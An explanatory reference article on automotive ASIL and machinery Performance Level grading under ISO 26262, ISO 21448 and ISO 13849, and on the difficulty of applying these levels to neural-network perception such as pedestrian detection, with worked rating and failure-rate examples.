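# Automotive and industrial safety integrity levels (ASIL and PL) and software that uses machine learning

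## Functional safety, integrity levels and trained software

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. A fence around a machine needs no control system to protect people, but a sensor that cuts the machine's power when someone opens the gate protects them only as long as the sensor, the wiring and the program all work. Engineers grade such functions by how much risk they must remove, and a higher grade requires more evidence from the maker. The grades are called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) for cars and Performance Levels (PL) for machines. Committees wrote both schemes for parts that wear out and for programs that people write line by line. Makers now want to use trained neural networks in some of these safety functions, mostly to interpret camera images.

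Some cars brake by themselves for pedestrians. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network marks the people in each image, and a controller applies the brakes if the car is about to hit one of them. Some mobile machines in factories also use a camera to stop when a person comes near. The two systems have much the same technology and purpose, but different standards apply to them, and an unnecessary stop has far worse consequences in one than in the other.

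### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic terms come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the vocabulary part of the general standard IEC 61508, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving machine. The vehicle standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) limits "hazard" to potential sources of harm caused by the vehicle's own behaviour, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard on an empty road.

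Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a heavy truck that rarely meets anyone on foot may carry a similar risk to a light trolley that moves among people all day. IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which allows some risk to remain. It ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society", which calculation cannot settle.

A safety function is a function whose failure immediately raises the risk of harm, such as stopping a machine when a person is near. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, functional safety needs requirements for what the function does and for how likely it is to do it satisfactorily. For the machine, the first requirement might be "stop within one second when a person comes within four metres". The likelihood of stopping as required is the function's safety integrity, and an integrity level is a grade for it. IEC 61508 has Safety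 Integrity Levels (SIL) 1 to 4. The car scheme runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, with the label QM, for "quality management", where no ASIL applies. The machine scheme runs from PL a to PL e. The last grade in each scheme is the strictest. The grade belongs to the function or the requirement, and only by extension to a camera or chip that helps carry it out.

Most safety functions work by bringing the equipment into a safe state. This is easy for the factory machine, because a stationary machine rarely hurts anyone and its designers can make it stop whenever the camera's output is uncertain. It is harder for a car at motorway speed, because needless sudden braking can cause a collision from behind, so its designers cannot make it stop every time. IEC allows for cases where a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the equipment.

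### Random and systematic failures

A safety function can fail because a part breaks, such as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell no longer holds its contents. Engineers call these random hardware failures. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, explains that nobody can tell when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many identical parts may be predictable, which is enough for probability calculations.

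ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the car standard ISO 26262, defines the failure rate λ as the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival, and treats it as constant, so a part survives for t hours with probability e^(−λt). If the chip that commands the brakes fails once in ten million hours, λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over a car's life of 8,000 running hours, the chip then has a 0.08 per cent chance of failing, or about 800 failures in a million cars. If the loss of any one of three parts disables a function, the function's failure rate is the sum of the three parts' rates. An engineer with a parts list and component data can therefore calculate the failure rate of the whole function and compare it with a target.

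For a single safety system that works continuously or on frequent demand, the lowest target IEC allows is an average of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years of operation. IEC considers this the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

ISO 26262 defines the failure rate for hardware only, because software does not wear out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design or code, and the failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose the people who specified the factory machine considered people in front of it but forgot about reversing. The program then ignores the rear camera whenever the machine backs up, in every copy the maker sells. The joint ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats the usual definition of such a systematic failure: one deterministically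 linked to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can eliminate. Replacing the chip does not fix the failure, and neither does adding a second, identical computer, because it has the same mistake.

How often such a mistake matters depends on how often machines reverse with someone behind them and on which mistakes are in the program. Engineers don't know which mistakes remain, because they would have corrected the ones they knew about. IEC therefore holds that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and the standards control these failures through the way people develop the software. They call for written requirements, reviews, tests and independent checks, with more rigour at higher levels. A maker who has met all the requirements of IEC 61508 may claim that the function, including its software, reaches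 its target failure rate.

The number behind a level is therefore calculated for hardware but set by convention for software. IEC states that the convention rests on experience and judgement from industrial practice, which is a decent basis for hand-written programs. ISO/IEC describes how attention moved from random to systematic failures once software began to carry out safety functions. It finds a robust body of knowledge on avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, but only limited information on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems.

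### The family of standards

IEC wrote IEC 61508 as a general standard, partly so that committees in particular industries could base their own standards on it. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. The first edition, in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and the 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Machine builders use either ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by Performance Level, or IEC 62061, which grades them by SIL.

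IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the general standard's vocabulary, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The draft went to national committees for a vote in February 2025.

All these documents are voluntary. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use and leaves certification to independent bodies. A standard becomes binding when a law relies on it or a customer writes it into a contract.

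### How a network can be wrong without a fault

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. To train one to find pedestrians, developers feed it a large set of images in which annotators have marked every person. A program measures how far the network's output is from the marks and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights so that the formula stays the same in the product. They may later train a new version and release it as an update, and some systems continue learning in use. The network relies on whatever regularities separated people from background in the training images, and nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. If those images contained hardly anyone behind an umbrella, the network may overlook a person with an umbrella in the street, even though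 the chip calculates correctly and the code runs as its programmers intended.

More data helps, but not always. ISO/IEC warns that a model that keeps learning from common cases can get worse at handling rare but real ones. If a model learns in use, its behaviour also gradually drifts from what the engineers tested. A frozen network avoids this drift but keeps any gaps it had when it was frozen.

### Functional insufficiency and SOTIF

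Car engineers call this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortfalls.

The idea also applies outside machine learning. ISO's examples include a sensor with too short a range and a cruise control whose incomplete specification lets the car follow too closely. But ISO says these problems matter particularly for functions that use machine learning, and it explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the scope of ISO 21448.

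An insufficiency can remain in a system for years without effect until a triggering condition, some specific circumstance on the road, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's weak classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its angle or the light. Much of the work under ISO 21448 consists of looking for such conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

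For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the division of labour looks like this:

| What happens | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory cell in the brake controller fails | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A coding error discards detections at the edge of the image | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| The network overlooks a pedestrian against low sun | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |

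The categories in the last two rows can overlap. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes systematic faults as errors of specification and design that make a system fail for a particular combination of inputs or in a particular environmental condition. A network that fails to detect people against low sun fits that description fairly well. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. It separates the two because they need different remedies, and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it.

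Some people who have to work with both standards doubt the usual split between them. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams, and they find the split misleading for such cars. They point out that other industries treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety, and that keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra work. The split can also leave gaps. If nobody writes a requirement about bad road surfaces into the description of the function, work under ISO 26262 will never yield a safety measure for potholes.

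Their main complaint is that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car has to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. Werling and colleagues note that no current perception system does this with "probability 1". Enough testing will always find a violation, and improving the system makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. A team that had to resolve every violation, as it would an ordinary bug, would never release the car. The BMW authors recommend their own framework, but the example does not depend on it.

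A function can be hazardous even if its hazard analysis assigns no ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a perception system judges suitable. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rated unintended activation QM (no ASIL) because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis of the same function still found a hazard. If the perception system wrongly accepts a road, drivers let go where they need to steer, even though no hardware or software has failed. The study is a desk exercise that assumes the remaining risk is too high instead of measuring it, so it doesn't show how often such hazards cause harm.

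ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so the builder of a factory machine cannot rely on it, even though the machine's camera can overlook a person for the same reasons as a car's camera can. In 2024, ISO/IEC found that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some forbade it.

An ASIL or a Performance Level rests on a failure calculation for parts that break and on a development process for finding and correcting mistakes. When a neural network overlooks one pedestrian in several thousand, there may be no broken part to count and no line of code to fix, so it is unclear what a level means for such a component.

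## How a car function gets its ASIL

Carmakers assign ASILs early in a project, usually before anyone has designed a circuit or written code. Their engineers ask what the function could do wrong, where the car might be when that happens and who could still prevent harm. They turn the answers into three ratings and look up the level in a table. ISO 26262 calls this procedure hazard analysis and risk assessment.

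### From the item to the hazardous event

Engineers first define the item, which is ISO 26262's word for the system under analysis. For pedestrian braking, the definition covers the camera, the neural network, the controller and the link to the brakes, and describes what they should do. Engineers assess the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) points out, so a monitor that blocks false braking commands cannot lower the ASIL. This makes sense because how good the monitor has to be depends on the ASIL.

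Next, the engineers list malfunctions, such as braking too much, too little, too late or not at all. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), a study for the US Department of Transportation, did this for nine types of driver-assistance system on a city bus. For automatic emergency braking alone, it found 60 unsafe control actions and 81 scenarios that could cause one. Many unsafe control actions have the same effect on the vehicle, so the whole study lists only 18 hazards, including excessive braking and insufficient braking.

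A hazard's rating depends on the circumstances, since hard braking on an empty road may hurt no one. Engineers therefore combine each hazard with a driving situation and call the pair a hazardous event. Becker's team varied the speed, traffic, road surface and weather, and whether the bus passengers were standing. An analyst could lower almost any level by adding details, such as a cyclist, a wet bend and dusk, because each one makes the situation rarer. Ellims and Monkhouse warn against this "salami slicing" in *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), first presented in 2012.

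### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity (S) is the harm to people inside or outside the car. Exposure (E) is how often the car is in the situation. Controllability (C) is how likely the driver or somebody else is to avoid the harm after the malfunction. The table below gives the classes for each rating. Its frequencies and percentages come from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, as reported in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

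| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
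| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Analysts can also rate exposure by duration. E2 then means less than 1 per cent of driving time, E3 means 1 to 10 per cent and E4 means more than 10 per cent. According to Werling and colleagues, frequency suits a short event that demands a reaction, such as a vehicle cutting in, while duration suits a failure that can happen at any moment but does harm only if the car is in a hazardous situation at the time.

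If any of the ratings is zero, the event needs no ASIL. For the rest, ISO 26262 provides this table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
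| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) mentions a shortcut for finding the ASIL, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. This works because the classes are roughly logarithmic, so adding their numbers is a crude way of multiplying probabilities. Going from C1 to C2, for example, raises the share of people who cannot avoid harm from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

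Finally, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard or limit its effects. If a goal covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them.

### A needless stop and a missed pedestrian

Pedestrian braking can go wrong in two directions, and they get very different levels.

Suppose the car brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there, with another car close behind. A rear-end collision at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. The false command could come at any moment, so exposure is rated by duration, meaning the share of driving time that another car is following that closely. If that share is a few per cent, exposure is E3. The driver behind has very little time to react, which suggests C3 for controllability. The three ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

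Published ratings are similar. Abbaspour and colleagues put some kinds of unintended braking at ASIL C. Guideline J2980, from the engineering association SAE International, gives a range of B to C for excessive braking in cars. Becker and colleagues arrived at QM to C for buses, and the low ratings were for systems that work at low speed in depots. They had to compare their results with the guideline because most carmakers keep their ASILs private for competitive and liability reasons.

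Now suppose the network misses a real pedestrian in town and the car does not brake. Severity is again S3. The brake pedal still works and the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the function matters only when the driver fails to brake in time. That happens perhaps a few times a year, which is E2. If analysts accept that 99 per cent of drivers would usually avoid the harm, controllability is C1. The sum is 6, which means QM.

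The C1 rating is open to challenge because it depends on the driver reacting, and automatic braking exists for moments when the driver is not. The argument for a low rating is that a car whose automatic braking fails to activate is about as dangerous as the same car without the function, but this holds only as long as drivers don't come to rely on it. With E3 and C2 instead, the same event would be ASIL B. Becker's team rated insufficient braking from QM to B, assuming that the bus driver could still stop the bus with the pedal. The J2980 range for cars is QM to D, but it includes failures of the brakes themselves.

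A function can be rated above QM even when the driver remains responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues rated a hands-off driving function QM, with its hazard at S2 and C2. The table gives QM for that pair only at E2 or below, so the situation must also be rare.

These ratings affect how engineers tune the network. A pedestrian detector usually gives each detection a score, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer needless stops but more missed pedestrians. If needless stops are rated ASIL C and misses are rated QM, designers have good reason to set the threshold high. Becker and colleagues describe a related conflict on buses, which may have to brake earlier and more gently so that standing passengers don't fall. They note that a system that can react sooner may have more false alarms.

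### Taking the driver away

SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver supervises all the time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Levels 4 and 5 the car doesn't depend on a driver. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to generally rise to C3 from Level 3 up, because the person in the car may be unable to do anything.

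For the missed pedestrian, changing C1 to C3 raises the sum from 6 to 8, which is ASIL B. BMW's engineers gave the same three ratings to a partly blocked lane in a worked example for their Level 3 car. Removing the driver also raises exposure, because the function is then needed for every person who walks into the car's path, not only when a driver has failed to brake. In a city, that happens on almost every drive. S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, so the same mistake by the same network has gone from QM to ASIL D.

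Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, applied the procedure to a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. It is less clear whether controllability still means much without a driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the controllability classes depend on an attentive driver and cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. This is a little too strong, since the ratings also cover whether other people at risk can avoid harm. A pedestrian may jump out of the way of a slow vehicle, though there is little chance of this at higher speeds.

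Shinde and colleagues propose two supplementary measures, transferability and predictability, neither of which is part of ISO 26262. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe condition before harm occurs. They would grade it from T0 (best) to T3, using a cautious statistical estimate of how often the handover succeeds. They also compare the designed grade with the grade the evidence supports in a particular place, since a plan to stop on the hard shoulder fails if the shoulder is blocked. Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

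### The hardware targets

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware that become stricter as the ASIL rises. It uses three measures because a total failure rate alone would not show how the failures arise.

A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself because no mechanism guards against it. A residual fault does the same in a part that has a safety mechanism, because the mechanism misses it. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate λ that belongs to neither group:

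SPFM = 1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ_total

A latent fault does no harm at first, and neither the system nor the driver notices it. A dead monitor is the typical case, since the car drives normally until the part it was watching fails as well. The latent fault metric (LFM) is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden in this way:

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

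The third measure is the average probability per hour, over the car's life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | no target |
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ |

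The values for B and the latent fault value for C are recommendations. At 10⁻⁸ violations per hour, a million cars that each run for 8,000 hours would have about 80 violations in total.

For example, the parts of a brake controller might together fail 500 times in a billion hours. A monitor checks the controller's commands but misses 4 of the 500 failures, which cause needless braking. The single-point fault metric is therefore 1 − 4/500, or 99.2 per cent. Of the other 496 failures, 30 disable the monitor without anyone noticing, so the latent fault metric is 1 − 30/496, or 94 per cent.

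The 4 undetected failures contribute 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the hourly figure. Cases where the monitor fails first and one of the remaining 466 failures follows add an average of about ½ × (3 × 10⁻⁸) × (4.66 × 10⁻⁷) × 8,000, or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, over 8,000 hours, which is negligible. The controller meets all three targets for ASIL D. With a cheaper monitor that misses 12 failures, the single-point fault metric falls to 97.6 per cent and the hourly figure rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The controller then fails ASIL D but still meets ASIL C, the level of the needless stop on the motorway.

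The controller would get the same three results whether the network missed one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million.

### How far raters disagree

The table is exact, but the ratings that go into it are judgements. Khastgir and colleagues tested these judgements by asking twelve functional safety practitioners, in three groups, to assess a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, one group each chose ASIL A, B and C in the first round. Most members then changed groups, and in the second round two groups chose ASIL C and the third chose QM. All three had agreed on a severity of S3 by then, so the difference came entirely from their exposure and controllability ratings.

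For the pedestrian collision, exposure was the rating that varied most, although the organisers had expected everyone to choose E4. Written rules for severity and controllability did not help at first. In the third round the groups again gave three different levels for the collision and three for needless braking. They did not all agree on ASIL A for needless braking until the fourth round. This was a single workshop with little information about the pod, so it can't be used to estimate how often real projects go wrong. Most of the participants had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the spread.

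Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the two readings of exposure and the unclear boundary between "a few times a year" and "once a month". A driver may stop at a pedestrian crossing on every trip, which is E4 by frequency, yet spend less than 1 per cent of driving time there, which is E2 by duration. With S3 and C3, the first rating gives ASIL D and the second gives ASIL B. The German car industry association publishes a catalogue of situations with exposure ratings, which reduces the guesswork. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, ratings vary even with good tables, which is a reason to rate pessimistically. Carmakers have a financial reason to rate optimistically, because lower levels are cheaper to develop.

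Controllability is hard to rate because people react so differently. Ellims and Monkhouse cite braking reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4. They had to assess how drivers would cope if an electric motor inside one wheel failed and pulled the car to the side. In 89 test runs, drivers generally began to correct the steering within half a second, because they already do this by reflex in gusts of wind. Few drivers have a practised reflex for a car that brakes by itself on a clear road. Ellims and Monkhouse also complain that ISO 26262 does not account for partial control. A driver who brakes too late to avoid hitting somebody may still save that person's life by slowing from 50 km/h to 20.

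Shared training seems to help engineers agree. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force. Two engineers reviewed each case after a common calibration phase and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, though they were checking existing analyses of one malfunction, which is easier than starting from nothing. Nine language models did much worse on the same material. Of the cases with an ASIL, they rated 14.9 per cent as QM, and 41 per cent when the prompt told them to reason step by step first.

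### What the letter applies to

Each level in IEC 61508 corresponds to a range of failure rates, but an ASIL does not. In ISO 26262, ASIL B and ASIL C share one hourly target, ASIL A has none, and the targets cover only random hardware failures. Werling and colleagues calculate how often a hazardous behaviour may occur, but they still have to derive the ASIL from the S, E and C classes because the standard gives no way to convert that frequency into an ASIL. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 26262 for leaving risk implicit and for merging risk reduction with integrity. The ASIL has to represent both how much rarer an accident must become and how far the measure that prevents it can be trusted.

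An ASIL applies to a requirement, so the same camera and network can be subject to two levels. In the car with a driver, "do not brake hard without cause" may carry ASIL C while "brake for pedestrians" carries QM. Detailed requirements inherit the level of the safety goal above them, unless engineers split it between independent parts. The same hazard can also get different levels in different systems. Becker and colleagues rated unwanted acceleration ASIL C in adaptive cruise control, where the bus might hit someone at over 30 miles per hour, and ASIL A in a parking system.

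Suppliers nevertheless advertise parts by level. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor design with an ASIL D certificate. Such a certificate means that a carmaker can use the part in functions up to ASIL D if the use matches the supplier's assumptions. The processor runs each program on two identical cores and compares the results. This detects a fault in one core, but if the neural network overlooks a pedestrian, both cores produce the same wrong result and the comparison does not detect the error.

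A correct ASIL does not make a car safe if the safety goal is wrong. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that when a goal relies on drivers doing something they will not do in an emergency, the car remains unsafe even if its makers develop everything to ASIL D.

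## How a machine's safety function gets its performance level

Machine builders, like carmakers, use a few judgements about risk and a lookup table to find the level a safety function needs, called the required Performance Level (PLr). Their table is cruder than the carmakers', but the calculation that follows covers the whole function, from the sensor to the switch that cuts the power. Builders design the function, calculate the PL it achieves, and change the design if that level is too low. The rules are in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) explains them with 30 example circuits. It is a free guide from IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

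### From the risk to the required level

Builders use a safety function only when they cannot design a hazard away. The IFA guide gives the example of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. Its blade can injure a hand even when it is still, so the designers link it mechanically to the bar that clamps the paper, and the bar covers the blade at the top of its travel. This measure needs no control system and therefore no PL. But operators have to align the paper directly under the blade, so protecting them from its movement requires safety functions, such as one that stops the blade as soon as the operator lets go of either of two buttons.

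For each safety function, builders rate severity, frequency and the possibility of avoiding harm, each at one of two levels. Severity is S1 for slight injuries that normally heal and S2 for serious injuries or death. A companion ISO report sets the dividing line at two days off work. Frequency is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there, and F1 otherwise. Builders count everyone's exposure together, so the rating is F2 if twenty workers each walk past once an hour. The possibility of avoiding harm is P1 if a person can escape under certain conditions and P2 if escape is hardly possible.

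| Severity | Frequency | Avoidance | PLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a |
| S1 | F1 | P2 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P2 | e |

Suppose the factory machine that uses a camera to stop for people weighs a tonne and drives through a hall where it meets somebody about once a minute. It can crush a person, so severity is S2, and frequency is clearly F2. The choice between PLr d and PLr e then depends on avoidance.

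The 2023 edition adds an aid for this rating, in which builders grade five factors: how well trained the users are, how much time they have to escape, how much room they have, whether they can notice the danger and how complex their task is. One grade in the worst class is enough for P2. The time factor falls into that class if the machine moves faster than about 1 metre per second, so at 1.2 metres per second the camera function needs PLr e. At 0.2 metres per second, with open space and trained staff, the builder could choose P1, which gives PLr d. Only a physical limit on speed, such as low gearing, counts towards P1, because a controller that limits speed through a software setting might fail.

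Builders may lower the PLr by one level if they have evidence that the hazardous event is unlikely, such as the accident record of comparable machines. They may not go below the level those machines already have, because that level might be the reason for the good record. For example, accidents on paper guillotines are rare, but makers already build the machines' safety functions to PL e, so Hauke and colleagues keep PLr e.

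If a standard for a particular type of machine sets a performance level, that standard takes precedence. ISO acknowledges that every method of estimating risk gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. It also based most of the examples on stationary factory machines and did not consider whether mobile machines have special requirements, so builders of mobile machines have less guidance.

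### Failures per hour, SIL and ASIL

Each PL corresponds to a range of the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). These ranges also link PLs to the SILs of IEC 62061, the other machine standard.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
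| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

No performance level corresponds to SIL 4 because the committees assume that machines do not pose risks that large. ISO 13849 covers only safety functions needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure per demand.

The link to SIL lets a builder put a SIL 2 controller into a PL d function. It works less well in the other direction because, according to Hauke and colleagues, IEC 62061 excludes complex subsystems developed under ISO 13849. IEC proposed merging the two machine standards in 2011, but the committees gave up in 2015.

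No such conversion table is possible for ASIL, because it would have to equate PL c with both ASIL B and ASIL D. Suppose a person crosses the path of a slow vehicle once a day, can step clear six times out of ten and would otherwise break an arm. If the vehicle is a factory machine, the ratings are S2, F1 and P1, and the result is PLr c. If it is a car that somebody drives once a day, the ratings are roughly S1, E4 and C3, and the result is ASIL B. If the collision would instead kill the person, the machine stays at PLr c, because S2 already includes death, but the car's severity rating rises to S3 and the result to ASIL D.

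ISO 13849 and ISO 26262 set different thresholds for exposure and for the chance of avoiding harm. Under ISO 13849, one crossing a day is rare for a machine because the dividing line is once every 15 minutes. The same frequency puts a car in the top exposure class under ISO 26262 because the crossing happens on almost every drive. If a person can step clear in more than half of cases, ISO 13849 gives its best grade for avoiding harm, while ISO 26262 puts anything below 90 per cent in its worst controllability class.

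The hourly failure limits also differ. PL e allows just under 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is the limit for ASIL B and C, while ASIL D allows only 10⁻⁸. A machine that runs 4,000 hours a year for 20 years accumulates 80,000 hours, ten times the 8,000 hours of a typical car, so the same hourly rate leads to ten times as many failures per machine as per car.

A PL applies to a complete function, whereas an ASIL is assigned to a requirement, and each standard has its own rules for software. A builder who wants to use an ASIL D-certified processor in a machine has to reassess the processor's failure data and development records under the machine standard.

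### The four ingredients of an achieved level

Builders can calculate the PFH with any recognised method. Most use the simplified method in ISO 13849, which has four inputs: the category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage and a score for measures against common-cause failures. They apply it to each subsystem, such as the sensor unit or the pair of switches that cuts the power.

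The category describes how a subsystem behaves when something in it breaks. Categories predate Performance Levels and date back to a 1996 European standard. A channel is a chain of parts that can carry out the subsystem's task by itself.

| Category | Behaviour when a fault occurs | Mean time to dangerous failure | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel; a fault can disable the function | at least low | none | b |
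| 1 | As B, but well-tried components make a fault less likely | high | none | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests; a fault can disable the function until the next test | at least low | at least low | d |
| 3 | No single fault disables the function; some faults stay hidden and can add up | at least low | at least low | e |
| 4 | Neither a single fault nor a build-up of hidden faults disables the function | high | high | e |

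A camera with an image processor cannot be in category 1. Hauke and colleagues explain that microprocessors never count as well-tried components, because they fail in too many ways and their makers change them too often. Without tests or a second channel, the camera unit can therefore reach only PL b.

Category 2 is hard to meet for a safety function that is needed often. The tests must run either at least 100 times as often as the demands, or at each demand and fast enough to stop the machine before anyone gets hurt. If a person triggers the function once a minute, the first option requires a test every 0.6 seconds. The equipment that evaluates the test results must also be separate from the channel. A test that exists only in software and cuts the power through a signal from that software does not qualify. Two copies of a program on one processor do not normally meet category 3 either,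 because one hardware fault can stop both.

The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) measures how reliable the parts are. It counts only failures that prevent the safety function, so a broken wire that stops the machine does not matter here. If a data source does not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, builders may assume that half are dangerous. From 3 to under 10 years counts as low, from 10 to under 30 as medium, and from 30 to 100 as high. For a channel, the failure rates of the parts add up:

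1 / MTTFD(channel) = sum of 1 / MTTFD(part)

Two parts with 60 and 90 years, for example, make a channel with 36.

Switches and valves wear out through use, so their makers give a number of operations instead of a time. B10D is the average number of operations after which 10 per cent of the parts have failed dangerously. Builders convert it with this formula:

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

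The 0.1 comes from assuming a constant failure rate. The share of parts that have failed after time t is then 1 − e^(−t/MTTFD), which reaches 10 per cent at roughly a tenth of the MTTFD. Dividing B10D by the operations per year gives the time at which 10 per cent have failed, and dividing that time by 0.1 gives the approximate MTTFD.

In most cases the method caps the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years. One dangerous failure in 100 years is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the range for PL c. So a single channel without tests cannot exceed PL c, however good its parts are.

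Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic tests detect. Coverage from 60 to under 90 per cent counts as low, from 90 to under 99 as medium, and 99 or more as high. Builders take a typical value for each test from a table and weight it by how often the part fails:

DCavg = sum of (DC / MTTFD) / sum of (1 / MTTFD)

If tests catch 99 per cent of dangerous failures in the 60-year part above and 60 per cent in the 90-year part, the average is 83 per cent, which counts as low.

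Two channels are of little use if a common-cause failure, such as one from heat, dirt or a voltage surge, disables both. Builders of category 2, 3 and 4 subsystems therefore score their precautions against such failures and need at least 65 of 100 points. Protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination gives 25 points, different technologies or designs in the two channels give 20, and physical separation gives 15. The remaining points are for measures such as overvoltage protection and staff training.

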